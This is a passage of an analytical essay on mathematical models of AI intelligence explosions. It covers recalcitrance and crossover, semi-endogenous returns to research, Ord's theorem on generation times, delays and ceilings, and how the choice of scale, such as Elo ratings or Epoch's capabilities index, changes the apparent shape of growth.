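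Kurzweil's objection that a finite world can't yield infinite knowledge is a weak reason to prefer his double exponential, because finite resources would eventually stop any exponential growth, double or ordinary.

### The crossover from human to machine effort

People don't stop doing research on the day that computers start. Moravec considered it most realistic to let them carry on at a steady pace while computers gradually overtake them. With the exponential link, this means

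dW/dt = 1 + V, and so dV/dt = V + V²

The V and V² terms are equal at V = 1. When V is far below 1, the V term dominates and computing power grows exponentially, as it did when people worked alone. When V is far above 1, the V² term dominates and growth is hyperbolic.

In the exact solution, the singularity comes one of the original doubling times after computers contribute as much to research as people do. If people working alone would double computing power every two years, computers contribute a hundredth as much as people about thirteen years before the singularity, a tenth as much seven years before, and an equal amount two years before. Someone who waited for machines to do half the research before taking the curve seriously would have two years left. For most of the previous decade, they would have seen close to ordinary exponential growth.

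Bostrom made this handover the centre of his model in *Superintelligence*. He called it the crossover, the point beyond which the system's own work contributes more to its improvement than everyone else's. His basic equation is

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by how capable that effort is, and recalcitrance is again the effort needed to raise intelligence by one unit. If outside effort is a constant c and the system contributes effort equal to its own intelligence G, the equation becomes dG/dt = (c + G)/R(G), where R(G) is now the recalcitrance at level G, not Solomonoff's budget.

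If recalcitrance is a constant k, the speed is (c + G)/k. Before the crossover, outside effort adds roughly the same amount to G each year. Afterwards, the system's own effort exceeds the outside effort, and growth approaches an exponential.

If recalcitrance falls as k/G, the speed is G(c + G)/k. This is Moravec's equation with different constants, so it has the same solution. G grows exponentially before the crossover, and the time from the crossover until G becomes infinite equals the doubling time of that early growth. For example, if outsiders alone would double G every eighteen months, G becomes infinite eighteen months after the crossover. If recalcitrance were constant and the doubling time eventually settled at eighteen months, G would have tripled in the eighteen months after the crossover.

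*Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* adds a case in which recalcitrance rises in proportion to G, perhaps because a more intelligent system is more complex and takes more intelligence to understand. The rise in difficulty cancels the rise in ability, so G grows linearly after the crossover. The same feedback loop produces linear, exponential or hyperbolic growth, depending on how recalcitrance changes with G.

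Bostrom's evidence that recalcitrance might fall as 1/G came from Moore's law. The inference assumes that a roughly constant effort made computers exponentially faster, so that each further unit of speed took less effort than the last. Bostrom himself mentions that the effort wasn't constant, because chip companies kept putting more resources into development and manufacturing.

A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that G has grown by g percent a year while the effort behind it has grown by h percent a year. Recalcitrance is effort divided by speed, so it must have changed as G^(h/g − 1). After the crossover the effort is G itself, and dividing it by this recalcitrance gives

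p = 2 − h/g

With constant effort, h is zero and p is 2. If effort grew half as fast as G, p is 1.5. If effort grew as fast as G, p is 1 and there is no explosion. If it grew faster than G, growth slows after the crossover. The same exponential record of progress is therefore compatible with any of these outcomes, depending on how fast effort was growing at the time.

*Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* cites a 2013 study by Nagy and colleagues of industries whose costs fell exponentially. In a variety of these industries, production doubled faster than costs halved. Production is a poor measure of effort, since making more of something isn't the same as researching it. But by that measure h would be greater than g and p would be below 1, which removes much of the support that Moore's law seemed to give to p = 2.

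Outside effort wouldn't stay constant near the crossover either. According to *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's summary of Bostrom's chapter, he expects it to rise because a system that reaches human level would attract interest and investment, and because a project could grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more hardware. More outside effort would bring the crossover's consequences forward, though a larger c doesn't change the exponent.

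In Bostrom's simplest version the system contributes nothing to its own improvement until it reaches some threshold, and then contributes everything it has. Martin (2020), in *Modelling Continuous Progress*, replaced this jump with a gradual switch. With recalcitrance falling as 1/G, his equation is

dG/dt = G × (c + s × w(G) × G)

The weight w(G) is the share of the system's intelligence that it can apply to improving itself. It follows a logistic curve, which rises in an S-shape from near 0 to near 1. The curve is centred on the level of G at which Martin assumes the system has artificial general intelligence. The parameter d sets the curve's steepness, and an infinite d reproduces Bostrom's jump. The constant s scales the strength of self-improvement.

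Martin found that with a more gradual switch, growth rises above the old exponential earlier and more smoothly. In one pair of runs, the gradual version reached general intelligence at time 1.5 and the abrupt version only after time 2. The gradual version gets there sooner because a weak system already contributes a little, whereas in the abrupt version it contributes nothing until it reaches the threshold.

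He also wanted to reproduce a definition of slow takeoff by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which world output completes a doubling in four years before it first doubles in one. With a strong self-improvement effect (s = 5), and with time scaled so that output at first doubles every 23 years, the gradual version gave successive doublings of about nine years, four years and one year. Martin reports that the abrupt version gave two doublings of 23 years and then one of about a year. His equation gives about fourteen years for the second, because the switch comes partway through it. Even with this correction, the two versions differ, because the abrupt one goes directly from a doubling of more than a decade to one of a year.

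Martin called the scaling to the real economy "irresponsible", and these settings were only the second he had tried. The logistic curve levels off at 1, so at high G the speed is still proportional to G². The gradual switch changes how much warning people get, but the explosion comes from the 1/G recalcitrance he took from Bostrom. Martin noticed the same structure in an older model, Yudkowsky's chip engineers who run on their own chips. In his comparison, the equation for that model is dy/dt = e^y, where y is the time the engineers have experienced. The speed at which y grows then follows exactly the same hyperbola as Bostrom's G. Yudkowsky's y is also the same quantity as Moravec's W.

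### When ideas get harder to find

Growth economists start from the fact that the number of researchers grew exponentially in the twentieth century while the rate of economic growth stayed roughly constant. If each researcher had added the same percentage to technology as before, growth would have sped up. Their explanation is that new ideas had become harder to find. Their models are called semi-endogenous because research drives growth but growth lasts only as long as the research workforce keeps expanding for reasons outside the model.

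Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies this approach to AI software. In these models G is software efficiency, the amount of AI work that a fixed stock of chips can do. With L researchers, a standard form of the equation is

dG/dt = kL^λ G^(1−β)

The exponent λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ = 0.5, doubling the rate takes four times as many researchers because teams duplicate one another's work, which economists call the "stepping on toes" effect. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β = 0, a fixed team raises G by the same percentage every year, but if β is above 0, that percentage declines as G rises.

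As long as people do the research, L grows at its own pace whatever happens to G, and there is no explosion. Now let AI systems do all of it, with the number of chips fixed. Doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so L is proportional to G. Putting G in place of L gives

dG/dt = kG^(1+λ−β), so p = 1 + λ − β

Growth is faster than exponential when λ is greater than β. This can happen even if ideas become harder to find, as long as the additional researchers more than make up for the additional difficulty.

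Sandberg describes a growth model in which capital also goes into research, and the same rule applies. With a fixed population, a singularity can occur if the exponents on past knowledge and capital add up to more than 1. The exponent on labour is left out of the sum because labour can't grow, but automation brings it in. The same feedback loop may have operated once before, through births. In the economist Michael Kremer's model, which Sandberg summarises, better technology supports a larger population and a larger population improves technology, so population grows hyperbolically. Actual population stopped following that curve around 1970.

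Forethought states its condition with a different number, the returns parameter r. This is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. To connect it with λ and β, return to the period when people do the research and gather the terms in G:

G^(β−1) dG = kL^λ dt

Adding up both sides shows that G^β eventually rises in proportion to the accumulated total of L^λ. If the workforce grows exponentially, that total rises in proportion to L^λ itself, and cumulative effort rises in proportion to L. So G^β is proportional to cumulative effort raised to the power λ, and G is proportional to cumulative effort raised to the power λ/β. Each doubling of effort therefore brings λ/β doublings of G:

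r = λ/β

The conditions r > 1, λ > β and p > 1 are equivalent, but r and p differ in value, since p = 1 + λ(1 − 1/r). However large r becomes, p never exceeds 1 + λ.

Forethought explains the threshold with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, two researchers need three months for the six, four researchers need four and a half months for the eighteen, and progress slows. If each doubling instead takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, about 1.1 months and so on, and their total never exceeds eight months. Research gets harder in both cases, but progress speeds up as long as the number of papers required less than doubles each time, because the number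 of researchers doubles. The value of r is about 0.63 in the first case and about 1.7 in the second.

The parameter r determines which side of the threshold the model is on, but not the speed. The table compares no loss from parallel work (λ = 1) with a partial loss (λ = 0.5) at several values of r. In each case, the first doubling takes one month.

| λ | β | r | p | Each doubling takes, compared with the last | Blow-up |
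|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | no finite value | 2 | 50% | 2 months |
| 1 | 0.33 | 3 | 1.67 | 63% | 2.7 months |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 3 | 1.33 | 79% | 4.8 months |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% | none |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 100% | none |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.7 | 0.79 | 116% | none |
| 1 | 1.43 | 0.7 | 0.57 | 135% | none |

Forethought's illustrations match the rows with λ = 1 because its graph leaves out the losses from parallel work. Including them slows an explosion, but for the same r it also makes growth slow down more gradually in a fizzle. Software efficiency keeps rising during a fizzle, and the early gains can be large. With r = 0.7 and no losses from parallel work, the first five doublings take about 300 days, so efficiency rises about thirtyfold in the first year.

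The older models belong in the first row. Solomonoff, the exponential version of Moravec and Bostrom's falling recalcitrance all have λ = 1 and β = 0, so ideas never get harder to find. Solomonoff's second equation can include both effects. If G scientists raise computing power per dollar, x, at the proportional rate AG^λ/x^β, then once G is large, dG/dt rises as G to the power (1 + λ)/(1 + β). This exponent is above 1 exactly when λ > β, so the threshold is the same whether the new researchers come from buying cheaper machines or from running better software on old ones.

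This also resolves an apparent conflict between Bostrom and the economists, who can both be right because they measure effort differently. If λ = 1 and β = 0.5, then p = 1.5. When G quadruples, the effort needed to add one more unit of G halves, so Bostrom would say that recalcitrance is falling. But the effort needed for one more doubling of G doubles, so an economist would say that ideas are getting harder to find.

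Solomonoff disagreed with the economists about λ, though. He argued in an afterthought to his paper that two scientists who communicate very well produce far more than twice as much as one, and that the parts of a large machine would communicate better than any two people can. He therefore expected a machine n times as large to be much more than n times as productive. That would put λ above 1, and growth could then explode even with β = 1, where each doubling of G makes the next one require twice as much research. The economists' evidence for λ below 1 comes from human laboratories, where researchers can't transfer their thoughts directly. Neither side has measured λ for AI researchers at the scale the model concerns.

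Forethought gives several reasons for treating r as a constant. Researchers find the easy ideas first, and each idea tends to improve software by some percentage, so it is natural to compare doublings of effort with doublings of efficiency. In industries from shipbuilding to aerospace, costs have fallen by a steady percentage each time cumulative production doubled, and for transistors and solar panels this pattern lasted for decades. But Forethought acknowledges that these are mostly records of production, and describes the reasoning and evidence as largely speculative or indirect. The equation with λ and β is better founded than p = 2 because it accounts for rising difficulty, though it still assumes that difficulty rises at the same rate at every level of G.

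Moving from L to G also restricts what an explosion would be in this model. In Forethought's toy example, no AI researcher gets cleverer or faster. Better software only lets the same chips run more of them, so a thousandfold rise in G means a thousand times as many researchers of the original quality. Outside the toy example, Forethought puts ability and headcount on one scale by definition, counting an improvement in ability as a doubling if it raises the systems' total cognitive output as much as doubling their number would. With compute fixed, the semi-endogenous equation therefore describes growth in AI labour, whereas Good's argument was about machines that design better machines than any person could.

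## What delays and limits do to the curve

The savings account whose interest rate rose in proportion to its balance passed every finite sum within twenty years only because the bank added interest continuously. If the bank adds interest once a year instead, the balance is finite on every date, though it eventually exceeds what any real bank could pay. The $10,000 grows to about $95,500 by year 20, $20.7 million by year 25 and $23.5 trillion by year 27.

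The equation dG/dt = f(G) works like continuous interest, because every gain in G immediately starts to produce further gains. But AI developers have to design, train and test a system before it can help them build the next one. Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, compares this process to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps. Those steps are short enough for a smooth curve to describe them well enough, but a step in AI development can last months or years.

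### When system n builds system n + 1

Call the level of the nth system G_n. If each system adds an amount that depends on its own level, then

G_(n+1) = G_n + f(G_n)

If G starts at 1 and each step adds f(G) = G², its values are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, about 3.3 million and about 10 trillion. The number of digits roughly doubles at each step, which is double-exponential growth. If each step takes one year, G is 2 after the first year, whereas the solution to dG/dt = G² reaches infinity by then.

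With steps of fixed length, no rate law produces a singularity, provided f is finite at every level. Only finitely many steps finish before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so G is finite on that date. For example, with f = e^G and a start at 0, the levels after the first four steps are 1, 3.7, 45 and about 3 × 10^19, and the fifth has more than 10^19 digits, but all of them are finite. An exponent p above 1 still makes growth faster than exponential, but it no longer makes G infinite in finite time.

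Doubling times can shrink toward zero without a singularity. In the example with f = G² and one-year steps, G doubles about every 34 days during the fifth year and every 17 days during the sixth. The doubling time keeps halving every year, but there is no singularity because each generation still takes a year and only contains more doublings. Ord therefore tracks the generation time separately.

### Ord's theorem

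If the generation time varies, we can write T_n for the length of the nth trip round the loop. Ord proves that growth is singular exactly when the generation times T_n add up to a finite total and the gains in G add up to infinity. He calls the first the Zeno condition, because infinitely many steps then fit into a finite time, and the second the boundlessness condition.

If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many generations finish before any given date, so G is finite on that date for the reason already given. If the gains add up to a finite total, G never rises above its starting level plus that total, however many generations there are. A singularity therefore requires generation times with a finite total and gains with an infinite one. When both conditions hold, G passes any chosen level after finitely many generations, and every generation finishes before the date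 given by the starting date plus the total of the generation times. G therefore passes every level before that date.

Growth is singular only if the generation times have a finite sum and the gains have no limit, and greatly exceeding one condition can't make up for failing the other. Suppose the nth generation takes 1/n years and multiplies G by 2^G. Starting from 1, G has 620 digits after four generations, or 25 months. But the generation times add up to infinity, as the doubling times under f = G log G did, so there is no singularity. Now suppose the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to G. These times add up to about 100.6 years and the gains have no limit, so growth is singular. Yet G rises by only about 10 in the first ten years and by 100 in the first 64, and its total rise doesn't reach 1,000 until less than two days before the singularity. For the first sixty years,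 this loop would give people worried about AI much less cause for concern than the first one, even though its growth is singular.

Ord takes the theorem to show that singular growth depends almost entirely on shortening the loop. A curve gets steeper when each step rises further or takes less time, but only shorter steps can make it infinitely steep by a finite date. Solomonoff's series of halving times passes the test. The boundary between passing and failing series involves the same endless chain of logarithms as the blow-up integral.

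However, the theorem takes the generation times as given. To predict anything with it, a modeller needs a second law for how generation time depends on G, and that law is as opaque a parameter as the exponent p.

### Delays in a smooth equation

A modeller can also keep the smooth curve and put the delay inside the equation:

dG/dt = f(G(t − T))

With a delay of T, the speed today depends on the level of G a time T ago. Over the first stretch of length T, that earlier level is known and finite, so G rises by a finite amount. The same argument then applies to each later stretch, so G stays finite on every date if T is fixed. For example, if f = G², T is one year and G was 1 throughout the past, G reaches 2 after one year, 4.3 after two, 13 after three and 78 after four. If T shrinks towards zero fast enough, a singularity is possible again, as it is with steps.

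Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, put such a delay into the economists' equation. New software has to be in use before it can do research, so the size of the workforce depends on G in the past, while the difficulty of finding new ideas depends on G today:

dG/dt = kG(t)^(1−β) × G(t − T)^λ

Multiplying both sides by βG^(β−1) turns the left-hand side into the rate of change of G^β and leaves only the past level of G on the right. G^β therefore can't reach infinity in finite time, and neither can G, however large the returns parameter r = λ/β is. If r is above 1, the logarithm of G eventually grows by a factor of r in every period of length T. With a delay of three months and r = 1.386, the logarithm doubles about every 6.4 months. Without the delay, and with an initial growth rate that would double G every 4.5 months, G reaches infinity after 16.65 months.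 With the delay, G has risen only about tenfold by then.

As Li and colleagues point out, their proof fails if some of the feedback acts without the delay. Even a small immediate term can then send G to infinity in finite time. If 0.01G² is added to the example in which f = G² and T is one year, G is at least 78 after four years, and from that level the immediate term alone would take it to infinity in less than sixteen months. *Memory-induced blow-up solutions and their dynamical transitions in distributed delay differential equations* (2026) shows that solutions can also reach infinity in finite time in equations where the speed depends on a whole stretch of the past.

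A fixed delay also limits how much extra spending can speed up growth. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a reproduction number that compares how strongly a small gain in capability speeds up later research with how quickly research gets harder. When this number is above 1, small gains grow from one development cycle to the next. More chips and researchers make them grow faster, but the growth rate never exceeds the logarithm of the reproduction number divided by the delay. With a reproduction number of 2 and a delay of six months, no amount of spending can make a small gain double more than once every six months.

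### A shortest possible generation

Suppose that G doubles in every generation and that the first four generations take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. If the times kept halving, infinitely many generations would fit within 24 months, and G would be infinite by then. Designing, training and testing the new AI system in the twentieth generation would have to take about one minute.

Suppose that no generation can take less than one month. The first four generations are unaffected and end after 22.5 months, with G at 16. The fifth would have taken about three weeks but takes a month, and so does every one after it. From then on, G grows exponentially, doubling every month and multiplying by 4,096 each year. The doubling time is one-twelfth of what it was at the start.

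The table shows how long G takes to grow a millionfold, which requires twenty doublings, for different values of this floor.

| Shortest possible generation | Months until G has grown a millionfold |
|---|---|
| no limit | 24.0 |
| 1 day | 24.3 |
| 1 week | 26.8 |
| 1 month | 38.5 |
| 3 months | 72 |

Every floor in the table rules out a singularity, but a floor of one day makes almost no practical difference, while one of three months adds four years. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) defines an intelligence explosion as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time. Under that definition, any floor rules out an explosion, so even a millionfold rise in just over two years wouldn't count as one.

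The floor leads to exponential growth here only because each generation multiplies G by the same factor. If each generation added a fixed amount, growth would eventually become linear. If the factor kept rising with G, growth would stay faster than exponential even with the floor.

### How long the loops take

AI systems can improve through several loops at once, and some loops take far longer than others. The table combines estimates from Ord and from *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025). Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Post-training refines that model, and scaffolding is the software around a model that lets it use tools or work through a task in stages.

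| What improves | Time for one trip round the loop |
|---|---|
| Scaffolding | seconds |
| Post-training | as little as a day for some methods |
| Pretraining | about 3 months for a leading model |
| Chip technology | many months to bring into factories and produce in quantity |
| Number of chip factories | years |
| A successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines | decades |

Pretraining has been taking longer. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, finds that training runs for notable models have lengthened by a factor of 1.2 a year since 2010. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI puts the growth at a factor of 1.4 a year and estimates that lengthening runs beyond about 8.6 months won't be worthwhile. Runs might reach that length around May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029.

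The 8.6 months come from a trade-off. A longer run does more computation but has to start earlier, with worse chips and algorithms. If chips and algorithms together improve at a rate g, a run of length L that ends on a given date does effective computation proportional to L × e^(−gL), which is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold and hardware value 1.35-fold per year, so g is about 1.4 per year and 1/g is 8.6 months. If both improved ten times as fast, the longest worthwhile run would be 26 days, so faster progress alone would shorten the generation time. However, this formula gives the maximum length of a sensible run, and the theorem depends on how short a useful run can be.

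*Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note from Forethought, estimates how much retraining would slow a software-driven explosion. If training runs initially last 100 days, the explosion takes about three times as long as it would without retraining, and more than ten months unless the other assumptions are very extreme. With 30-day runs, it takes about twice as long, and usually more than seven months. These estimates are compatible with Ord's theorem, because a minimum training time rules out reaching infinity in finite time but can still allow most of the growth that people worry about to happen within a year or two.

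Making chips takes longer. Davidson and colleagues estimate that producing as many new chips as already exist would take about 12 months, because Nvidia's revenue from AI chips had been doubling at about that rate. More recently, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled every nine months since 2024, which by the same reasoning would shorten the estimate to nine months. Both figures describe an industry run by people, so they don't indicate how fast automated factories could become.

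Whether the fast loops can keep going without the slow ones matters more than the length of any one loop. Ord doubts that they can. An AI system could redesign its own scaffolding over and over in seconds, but he expects the gains to run out quickly if the model inside stays the same. Further progress then requires training a new model, so the slow loop sets the pace. But Davidson and colleagues argue that the fastest loops will be automated first, and that the resulting AI progress will shorten the slower ones. They also think that many of the slowest parts, such as basic materials science, contribute little to progress.

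They even find it conceivable that effective compute, meaning the amount of computation multiplied by software efficiency, could eventually double every day or so, about 100 times as fast as in recent years. Some of their evidence is that certain post-training improvements could be made and tested in a day. They also note that a population of fruit flies, brains included, can double within days. This shows that physics allows very fast copying of something that computes, but it is poor evidence about chip factories because nobody can run arbitrary software on a fly. They partly concede this in a note on fly brains. Ord's doubts about the fast loops seem better supported for now, because pretraining still takes months and has been getting longer.

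### A ceiling on G

So far G has had no upper limit. To add one, multiply the rate law for p = 2 by a factor that falls to zero as G approaches a ceiling K:

dG/dt = kG²(1 − G/K)

Take G = 1 at the start, k = 1 per year and K = 1,000. Solving the equation gives the time at which G reaches each level:

t = 1 − 1/G + (1/K) × ln[G(K − 1)/(K − G)]

The first part, 1 − 1/G, is the time growth would take without a ceiling. The last part is the delay the ceiling has caused so far. When G reaches 10, this delay is only twenty hours. The table compares several ceilings.

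| Ceiling K | G at 0.5 years | G at 0.9 years | G at 0.99 years | G at 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.97 | 8.2 | 23 | 28 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 9.8 | 70 | 184 |
| 1 million | 2.00 | 10.0 | 100 | about 87,000 |
| none | 2 | 10 | 100 | no finite value |

With K = 1,000, the path stays close to the uncapped one for almost all of the first year. G then climbs from 100 to 900 in less than five days. The growth rate, kG²(1 − G/K), peaks at G = 2K/3, where its derivative with respect to G is zero. G reaches that level, about 667, about two days after the end of year one. The curve then flattens out just below 1,000.

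This bend comes with less warning than the one in the logistic curve, which exponential growth follows when it meets a ceiling. The percentage growth rate in the logistic curve falls from the start, but here it rises until G reaches K/2. An observer who waits for it to fall will therefore learn about the ceiling only once G is halfway there.

Early data can't show where the ceiling K lies because the ceiling slows growth only by the fraction G/K. At G = 10, a ceiling of 1,000 slows growth by 1 percent, and a ceiling of one million slows it by a thousandth of a percent. To tell them apart, you would have to measure the speed of AI progress to within 1 percent and know exactly how fast G would grow without a ceiling. Even perfect measurements might not be enough, because the factor (1 − G/K) is only one way to model a ceiling, and one that stopped growth abruptly at 1,000 would have no effect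 below that level.

### What could stop the growth

Ord lists six kinds of ceiling, and the highest is the limit of intelligence itself. Even an ideal reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, would lose some unfair games and couldn't predict chaotic systems far ahead. Available resources set a lower ceiling, since the solar system has only one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars. Progress might also stop at the best possible silicon chip or neural network, even if some other technology could do better. Training data might not cover certain skills. The AI system that starts the process may also have flaws that stall the process before it reaches any of these limits.

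The differences matter because discussions of an intelligence explosion often assume that it ends at the highest ceiling, with a perfectly rational or nearly all-knowing machine. If an explosion can end at a lower ceiling, explosions that begin with different systems might end at different levels.

Some of these limits may also be overcome. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that a shortage of human-made data would slow an explosion without stopping it. Human experts can't supply examples of work above the human level, so AI systems would have to produce their own. Developers can already get better-than-human data in some areas through reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and receives a score. That works best where a score is easy to compute, and Ord suspects progress may level off where it isn't.

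Burtsev treats the ceiling as belonging to one research paradigm. As capability approaches it, research becomes so hard that the reproduction number falls below 1 and the self-amplifying phase ends. A new architecture or theory can then raise the ceiling and start another. In his scenarios, he labels capability at 50 percent of the ceiling artificial general intelligence and at 80 percent superintelligence. With the same ceiling, going from the first level to the second takes 72 years without feedback and less than six months with the strongest feedback he tries. He chose the strength of the feedback for illustration, so the timings aren't forecasts.

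Davidson and colleagues estimate that, before reaching physical limits, better software could raise effective compute about a trillionfold, better chips another millionfold, and more chips, powered by energy captured on Earth, a further hundred-thousandfold. For software, they assume that training the first AI system to match top human experts takes 10^29 operations, while a person learns with about 10^24. AI training could therefore become 100,000 times more efficient before it matched human learning. They guess that a further ten-millionfold gain is possible beyond that, but they are very uncertain. If past trends hold, the trillionfold software gain would amount to about four jumps in ability like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

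### Four phases

A floor on the generation time and a ceiling on G can both apply to the same explosion. Ord describes the resulting curve in four phases, which he numbers from zero:

- In phase 0, people do the research and G grows exponentially at the familiar pace.
- In phase 1, AI systems do more and more of the research and the generation time falls. The growth rate rises, so growth is faster than exponential.
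- In phase 2, the generation time has reached its floor, and G grows at a new and much faster exponential rate.
- In phase 3, G nears its ceiling, and the curve bends over into a plateau.

In the worked example, a long history of yearly doublings would be phase 0, and phase 1 would last until the generation time reaches one month. If the ceiling were a trillion times the starting level, phase 2 could last up to 36 more doublings, so it would end less than five years after the first generation began. A model of accelerating growth would describe phase 1 well but fail once phase 2 began, long before G neared its ceiling.

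The pattern relies on each generation multiplying G by about the same factor, which Ord finds plausible but doesn't show. It also relies on the floor taking effect before the ceiling. If the ceiling in the example were 10, G would level off before the generation time reached one month, and there would be no phase 2.

The phases could also repeat. In a scenario that Davidson and colleagues call "bumpy", software improves explosively but slows after roughly a thousandfold gain in effective compute. Better chips, and perhaps more factories, later drive a second acceleration. It starts slowly because these feedback loops take longer, but eventually becomes extremely fast.

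## What a single number hides

Every curve so far depends on the very weak assumption that some rate law governs G and the strong assumption that the numbers on G's scale mean something.

### A rate law for any curve

Any record of G that rises smoothly and never pauses satisfies dG/dt = f(G) for some function f. Each level of G occurs on exactly one date, so we can define f by matching each level to the slope of the curve on that date.

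This works even if G has no influence on its own growth. Imagine a laboratory whose progress depends only on the calendar, because its staff do most of their work in winter. With t in years from 1 January, let

G = 10t + sin(2πt)

G gains ten units every year. It rises at about 16.3 units a year on 1 January, when it stands at 0, 10, 20 and so on, and at about 3.7 units a year on 1 July, when it stands at 5, 15, 25 and so on. An analyst could propose a rate law in which the speed is 16.3 at every multiple of ten and 3.7 halfway between. That law would fit the whole record exactly, even though the speed depends on the time of year and not on G.

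The nonsense shows only when someone applies the law to a second case. A similar laboratory that opens on 1 July with G at zero starts at 3.7 units a year, but the law predicts 16.3. So the bare equation does imply something testable, that G always grows at the same speed from the same level, regardless of the date or who is doing the research. But testing this requires at least two histories, and there is only one for AI as a whole.

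Kurzweil's double exponential is a real example. Of his two derivations, only the network argument makes growth depend on G alone, since the other lets resources grow with the date. But the curve from the dated version satisfies a rate law too:

dG/dt = G × (a + c log(G/G0))

Here a is the growth rate of knowledge at the start and c is the growth rate of resources. Even with perfect records of G, you couldn't tell whether this formula describes a cause or a coincidence. The difference would matter if a disaster destroyed half of the world's knowledge but left its resources intact. The growth rate of knowledge would stay the same if it depends on the date, but if it depends on the amount of knowledge, it would drop by c log 2, which is about seven percentage points when c is 10 percent.

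The equation can be tested against a single history only once a modeller restricts f. A power law has only two adjustable numbers, k and p, so the speeds at two levels of G fix both, and the speed at a third level tests the power law. If G grows at speed 1 when it is 1 and at speed 3 when it is 2, then p is about 1.58 and the speed at 4 must be 9. A measured speed of 5 would refute the power law, but an unrestricted f could also fit that point. Any forecast of an explosion therefore comes from the restriction on f, not from the idea that G feeds its own growth.

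### The same progress on different scales

Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that even if everyone agreed on how to rank all AI systems by intelligence, the ranking wouldn't settle which numbers to give them. A ranking shows which of two systems is more intelligent, but not by how much.

Suppose one modeller uses G and another uses B = log G. Then dB/dt = f(G)/G, so if G grows exponentially at rate k, B rises by k every year. The two modellers agree about every system on every date, but the first reports compounding growth and the second reports steady progress.

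The table shows what happens to two rate laws, dG/dt = G and dG/dt = G², when a modeller switches to another scale, B.

| Scale B | Exponential growth in G becomes | Hyperbolic growth in G becomes |
|---|---|---|
| G² | dB/dt = 2B, exponential | dB/dt = 2B^1.5, hyperbolic |
| √G | dB/dt = B/2, exponential | dB/dt = B³/2, hyperbolic |
| log G | dB/dt = 1, linear | dB/dt = e^B, singular |
| 1 − 1/G | dB/dt = 1 − B, levelling off at 1 | dB/dt = 1, linear until B reaches 1 |

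The first two rows are examples of a general rule. If B = G^a, with a positive, the exponent p becomes 1 + (p − 1)/a. An exponent above 1 stays above 1, but the choice of a can make it any number above 1. Reporting that p is 3 rather than 1.5 is therefore meaningless without saying what one unit of G is.

Any rising path becomes linear if each level is labeled with the date on which the path reached it, because the label then goes up by one every year. Schools use a similar scale for reading. A child has a reading age of nine if she reads as well as the average nine-year-old, so the average child's reading age rises by exactly one year per year, however fast or slowly reading develops.

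### Chess ratings and the odds behind them

Ord's main example is the Elo rating, which ranks players of chess, Go and other games by their results against one another. It is based on the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each player a strength. A player with three times the strength of another has three-to-one odds of winning. An Elo rating is the logarithm of this strength, scaled so that 400 points correspond to a tenfold change in the odds.

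A chess program might gain 50 Elo points a year, starting at the same rating as an opponent that never improves. Its expected score is its average result per game, with a draw counting as half a win.

| Year | Elo lead | Odds | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 16 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 24 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The program's progress is linear when measured in Elo and exponential when measured in odds, while its expected score has almost reached its maximum. Ord complains that researchers describe chess AI as improving only linearly when they could just as well call the improvement exponential.

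Thorstad relies on the linear description. He cites a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, with similar results for protein folding, weather prediction and models of oil reservoirs. From this he argues that intelligence grows less than proportionally to computing power. For the games, though, that conclusion depends on the scale used to measure strength. If each doubling of computing power adds 100 Elo points, strength rises by 78 percent per doubling, slightly less than proportionally. At 120 points per doubling, strength would grow in proportion to computing power, and at 150 it would grow faster. In all three cases, the Elo rating grows only as the logarithm of computing power.

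Thorstad asks his opponents for other metrics that show consistent exponential growth, and says nobody has produced a plausible one. Playing strength would be a candidate, at least for games. He could fairly reply that thousand-to-one odds of winning don't make a program a thousand times as intelligent. But nobody has shown that equal steps in Elo are equal steps in intelligence either.

### A straight line on Epoch's index

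The Epoch Capabilities Index has the same problem. It combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model, using a method from educational testing that lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains that the method places model capabilities and benchmark difficulties on a single scale. A model whose capability C equals a benchmark's difficulty D should score about 50% on it, and the expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as C increases relative to D. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

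Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen linearly, by 14 points a year, since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The best non-reasoning models gained only 6 points a year. The trend starts with o1-mini at 137 and reaches Claude Fable 5 at 162 in June 2026.

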